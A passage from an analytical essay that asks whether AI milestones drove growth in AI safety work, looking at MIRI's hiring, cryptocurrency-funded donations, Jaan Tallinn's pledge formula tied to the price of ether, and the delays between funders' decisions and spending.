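Dates can mislead here, as they did for the Cambridge centre and the Georgetown grant. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission, an American regulator, confirmed an investigation of the leading AI companies. Axios reports that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the July attack, so it may not have been a response to the attack.

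It is also unclear how much of the response counts as growth in AI safety work. A pause in training adds no staff. Anthropic's 150 engineers already worked for the company, and much work on reliability and privacy is ordinary product safety. Still, 150 is a quarter of the number of technical safety researchers counted in 2025. If one in five of the engineers took up work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, that would be 30 people, as many as the 2025 count gave for DeepMind's whole safety team. Whether they stay in that work will matter more than the announcement. The response window for 2026 runs until the end of 2028.

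## Timing and whether money, organisations and arguments were in place

Perhaps Watson and AlexNet did alarm people, but nobody was in a position to employ them. This explanation concerns a field's absorptive capacity, its ability to turn new concern into paid work. That takes employers, funders and research problems. None of these can replace another, so the scarcest sets the limit:

new recruits = min(*W*, *H*, *M*, *P*)

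Here *W* is the number of people who want to join, *H* the number employers can take on, *M* the number funders will pay for and *P* the number for whom there is a useful problem. Suppose a milestone makes 40 people want to join, but employers can take on 10, funders will pay for 6 and there are useful problems for 2. Then 2 people join, and doubling the funding would not increase that number.

### What existed at each date

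| Milestone | Who could hire | Who could pay | What a newcomer could work on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watson, February 2011 | Two small institutes | Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn and a few others | No published list of open problems |
| AlexNet, autumn 2012 | The same two; the Cambridge centre had no staff yet | Much the same donors | Mathematics at MIRI, but little that used deep learning |
| AlphaGo, March 2016 | Over 50 organisations by the end of the year, many of them tiny | Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute's grants, individual donors | MIRI's agenda, and from June a paper on safety problems in machine learning |
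| OpenAI Five, the first AlphaFold and AlphaStar, August 2018 to April 2019 | MIRI, DeepMind, OpenAI, several university centres | Open Philanthropy, cryptocurrency donors, the Long-Term Future Fund, grants of Tallinn's money | Several published agendas |
| GPT-3 and the second AlphaFold, 2020 | The same, with new specialist organisations in 2021 | The same, with more money | The same, plus work on language models |

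In 2011, money was probably not the main limit on AI safety work. The Singularity Institute's four full-time employees earned an average of $56,500, based on the salaries in Karnofsky's notes of his conversation with the institute that February. The $500,000 the institute asked for in August would have covered almost nine more people at that rate, but it planned to hire two researchers. Its staff told Karnofsky that they were still laying the groundwork for a project to build safe AI. They thought the project could cost several million dollars a year once the groundwork was done and the right team was available.

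This supports the capacity explanation for recruitment. The explanation fits donations less well, because a charity can accept money long before it knows whom to hire. Thousands of alarmed viewers could have donated in 2011 whatever the state of the research, but gifts to the institute fell.

### The arguments and agendas of 2014 to 2016

Until Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, someone who wanted the full case for worrying about AI had to read a long series of Yudkowsky's blog posts, as Tallinn did. The book put the case in a form that people could hand to a sceptical academic or a busy donor.

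The Future of Life Institute's conference in Puerto Rico followed in early 2015. MIRI helped to organise it, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. AI researchers could now discuss AI safety with colleagues without seeming eccentric, and the resulting grant programme paid some of them to study it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* supplied the remaining part in June 2016 by describing problems that machine learning students could work on with skills they already had.

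Growth fits these dates fairly well, since estimated spending across the field roughly doubled in 2015 and again in 2016. MIRI's donors also responded before AlphaGo. Soares (2015), in *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser*, reported that it raised $631,957 from 263 people, the most of any MIRI fundraiser to that point. The 2016 fundraiser, held in the year of AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, raised $589,248 from 251 people, about $160,000 short of its goal. Later gifts made up the difference, but MIRI still described itself as "fairly funding-constrained". The published arguments seem to have mattered more to these donors than the match did. But deep learning was also advancing quickly in 2014 and 2015, so the dates alone can't separate the effects of the book and the conference from those of technical progress.

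Funders also have to find a published agenda convincing. In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. After commissioning reviews from eight academics, it tentatively judged that MIRI's research agenda had little potential to reduce the risk compared with other work it might support, and gave MIRI $500,000 instead. The foundation had the money and MIRI had room for more researchers, but they disagreed about the value of the research.

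### Testing the prediction on 2018 to 2020

If a lack of capacity held back a response in 2011, a comparable milestone should have had a larger effect later. Two champions losing a quiz and two professionals losing at *StarCraft II* are similar enough for a rough test. By 2018 there were many more employers and research problems, and much more money.

MIRI's vacancies provide an unusually direct test. In December 2017, MIRI planned to hire about ten research staff over two years, mostly software engineers (MIRI 2017). It had reserves to pay them and did not expect to run out of important work. It suggested that the coming year might be a good one for long-time supporters to help other projects.

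By November 2018, three months after OpenAI Five's matches at the *Dota 2* world championship, MIRI had two more research staff than a year earlier. It was looking for very good programmers and didn't require a doctorate, a background in machine learning or any research experience, according to MIRI (2018). AlphaFold's first win and the AlphaStar broadcast came over the next two months. MIRI still hoped to fill about eight places then, so an engineer who watched AlphaStar beat MaNa and wanted to change career could apply there.

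MIRI hired faster in 2019, but it had planned these posts before any of the matches, and no new recruit is on record as citing one of the games. The vacancies also don't prove that nobody was alarmed, because MIRI may have turned away many worried applicants. It wanted people who were as good as Google's best programmers and already took its problem seriously.

The test also gives weaker evidence that nothing happened after the later milestones, because as the field gained capacity its records grew larger and noisier, making the same response harder to see. However, the larger field also had more founders and grantmakers who could have said that a milestone had changed their plans.

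So capacity alone was not enough to produce growth. In the formula, if *H*, *M* and *P* are all well above zero and recruitment doesn't grow after a milestone, the most likely reason is that the milestone added very little to *W*. Watson may also have added very little to *W*, in which case more capacity in 2011 would have made no difference.

Existing capacity was also probably not strictly necessary. Someone with a fortune or a professorship can build an organisation, as the founders of the Cambridge centre did, whereas a graduate student usually needs one that already exists. A rich viewer of *Jeopardy!* could in principle have done the same, so the lack of employers explains the absence of new staff better than the absence of new institutes.

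Money can also arrive before the other parts are in place. MIRI received its largest gifts in 2021, while it was winding down a disappointing line of research. By then it was short of promising research, which a donor can't supply directly.

### Growth that followed donors' fortunes

A rival explanation is that safety work grew when its existing supporters became richer, regardless of recent advances in AI. MIRI's three best-documented windfalls all came in cryptocurrency, which can multiply in price within a year.

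| Year | Cryptocurrency gifts | Change in all contributions | Change without those gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | One gift, about a third of the year's total | +32% | About −11% |
| 2017 | About 42% of the year's total | +157% | About +50% |
| 2021 | Two gifts worth almost $20 million | +238% | A fall of a fifth or more |

Jed McCaleb, who created the Ripple payment system, made the 2013 gift in its token, XRP. CoinDesk's *Ripple Creator Donates $500k in XRP to Artificial Intelligence Research Charity* valued it at roughly $500,000, then the largest single contribution in MIRI's history. Without it, contributions would have fallen in 2013, the year after AlexNet, which makes a hidden response to AlexNet that year less likely.

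For 2017, MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) lists the largest cryptocurrency gifts:

- $1.01 million from an anonymous investor in Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network whose token is called ether. It arrived as a surprise on 30 May, according to MIRI's *Updates to the research team, and a major donation* (2017).
- About $765,000 from Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's inventor and co-founder.
- $367,575 in bitcoin from Christian Calderon.
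- $295,899 in bitcoin from three professional poker players, who were matching other people's donations to MIRI and nine other organisations.

These four contributions add up to $2.44 million, nearly all the cryptocurrency MIRI received that year. The remaining $3.4 million was about 50% more than the 2016 total, well below the 90% rise that would have stood out. Open Philanthropy's payment also rose, from $500,000 to $1.25 million. Excluding its payments from both years as well leaves growth of about 21%, almost exactly MIRI's average pace. The true figure is probably slightly higher, since the 2016 total still includes any cryptocurrency from that year. One large funder and a handful of cryptocurrency donors can therefore account for the entire apparent jump after AlphaGo.

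In May 2021 the amounts were much larger. According to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021), a long-time supporter gave tokens that MIRI sold for $15,592,829, and Buterin gave 1,050 ether worth $4,378,159. The same ether would have been worth about $754,000 at the lowest price of 2021, $718.11, so the day Buterin chose could change the dollar value of his gift almost sixfold.

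The last column of the table shows how few decisions produced the increases. It isn't an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, because taking out the largest gifts makes almost any year look worse, and some of these donors might have given dollars instead. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* counts 4,488 donors since 2000, but only ten have given $500,000 or more. Four of the ten made their money in cryptocurrency. *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn, 2020) reports that Tallinn, another of the ten, kept most of his personal wealth in it by 2020.

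### Tallinn's formula

Tallinn's giving followed the price of ether by design. Tallinn, in *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, announced a commitment for 2020 to 2024. For 2021 the minimum was:

20,000 × the lowest price of ether that year = 20,000 × $718.11 = $14.4 million

*Jaan Tallinn's 2020 Philanthropy Overview* reports $4.3 million in grants for all causes that year, about twice his minimum. *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* reports $22 million, a fivefold increase. Timelines Wiki, whose estimate for 2021 is a little lower, attributes the increase mostly to the price of ether combined with the pledge.

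No AI result could have changed the $14.4 million, because Tallinn had fixed the rule in advance. Only the other $7.6 million, about a third of the total, could have reflected new concern, and he does not say why he gave it. The rule kept raising his giving afterwards. In 2024 the lowest price was $2,100, which set a minimum of $42 million, and *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* reports $51 million in grants.

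Some of this money also reached the Long-Term Future Fund, which made 27 grants worth $1.65 million between November 2020 and the spring of 2021, more than it spent in all of 2020. Tallinn includes the fund among four grantmakers that shared $1.9 million of his money in 2021, though the fund's exact share is unclear. Rising ether prices therefore probably paid for part of the fund's expansion, which has no other recorded cause.

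### Delays between a decision and the spending it causes

Spending can follow a donor's decision by years:

| Decision | When MIRI could use the money |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's $3.75 million grant, 2017 | $1.25 million a year for three years |
| Open Philanthropy's $7.7 million grant, 2020 | Over two years |
| The anonymous $15.6 million gift, May 2021 | At most $2.5 million a year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million from 2025 |

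MIRI's *May 2021 Newsletter* (2021) compares the anonymous gift to a multi-year grant. The gift falls within GPT-3's response window, but its last third only became available well after ChatGPT's release. Anyone who dated responses by spending alone could credit ChatGPT with a decision the donor made 18 months before that release.

Even unrestricted money takes time to spend. MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018) reports that the fundraiser ending in December 2017 raised just over $2.5 million from 358 donors, twice the highest target. Two-thirds of it was in cryptocurrency. The institute wanted reserves for a year and a half and tried to raise enough each year to cover the next, which alone put about a year between a gift and the work it paid for.

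Hiring made the timing less predictable. MIRI spent less than it planned in 2017 because several researchers left. At the end of that year it expected to spend $2.8 million in 2018 and $3.5 million in 2019. It used the unexpected gifts to recruit more widely, and by November 2018 it had raised its estimates to about $3.5 million for 2018 and $4.8 million for 2019. It spent $6.05 million in 2019, 73% more than it had originally planned.

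MIRI links its higher spending in 2018 to the support it received in 2017. With a similar delay, a response to AlphaStar in 2019 might not appear in anyone's expenses until 2020 or 2021. Announcements of gifts and hiring plans are better evidence of a response than annual expenses because they come much closer to the decision to act.

### Were donors persuaded before they were rich?

A rise in the price of ether explains how much a donor can give, but not why they chose AI safety over malaria or an art museum. Someone could have become worried about AI while watching AlphaGo in March 2016 and given nothing until an investment paid off in 2017. Their donation would then look like a result of the cryptocurrency boom, even though they chose the cause because of the match.

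MIRI's donor numbers provide a little evidence for this. In 2017, 745 people or organisations contributed, 38% more than in 2016, and small and large donors both grew in number and gave more in total. A few of the newcomers may have had AlphaGo in mind. But in 2014, two years before the match, MIRI took part in a local fundraising campaign and had slightly more contributors than in 2017. The poker players' matching offer also gave people a reason unrelated to AI to donate in December 2017.

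Tallinn's case is the best documented. He became concerned about AI risk before ether made him richer, apparently because of arguments. GiveWell (2011) records him as saying that the Singularity Institute was the first group to bring the problem to his attention. Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* describes how he read Yudkowsky's essays, wrote to him, talked with him for four hours in a café and then gave $5,000. In a conversation published by EA Global (2018), Tallinn said that I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion had persuaded him.

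Kahn writes instead that Tallinn first became concerned through his experience as an early investor in DeepMind. Tallinn's own account from 2011 should probably carry more weight because it is much closer to the events. When Karnofsky spoke with the institute in February 2011, Tallinn was already a donor and had spent several days in the San Francisco Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal. Even if Kahn is right, Tallinn's concern would have come from contact with a young company's founders, not from a public milestone.

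The anonymous donor of 2021 has not publicly explained the gift. MIRI's announcement mentions an earlier gift from the donor in 2017, but its list of major donors gives the year as 2018. In either case, the donor was supporting MIRI before the AlphaStar broadcast and GPT-3.

Buterin had also given to MIRI in 2017, and his other gifts in May 2021 suggest that AI was a small part of his thinking that week. The forum discussion *Vitalik Buterin just donated $54M in ETH to GiveWell* lists them, including tokens with a face value of $1 billion for Covid relief in India and $330 million for research on ageing. MIRI received about 0.3% of the total at those prices, though the newer tokens lost much of their value as soon as the news spread. He may have given far more to AI safety by another route. *Vitalik clarified his relationship with the AI security organization FLI* (2026), a news item reposted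 by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, reports that he received tokens worth over $1 billion at their peak in 2021 and gave half of one kind to the Future of Life Institute, which would mean that a windfall determined the timing of that gift too.

The rival view fits Open Philanthropy less well. Its money came from Facebook, and its founders had been rich for years before the foundation made AI risk a priority in 2016, so new wealth can't explain why the field's largest funder began to give when it did. Karnofsky's opinion of the arguments, however, had changed by then.
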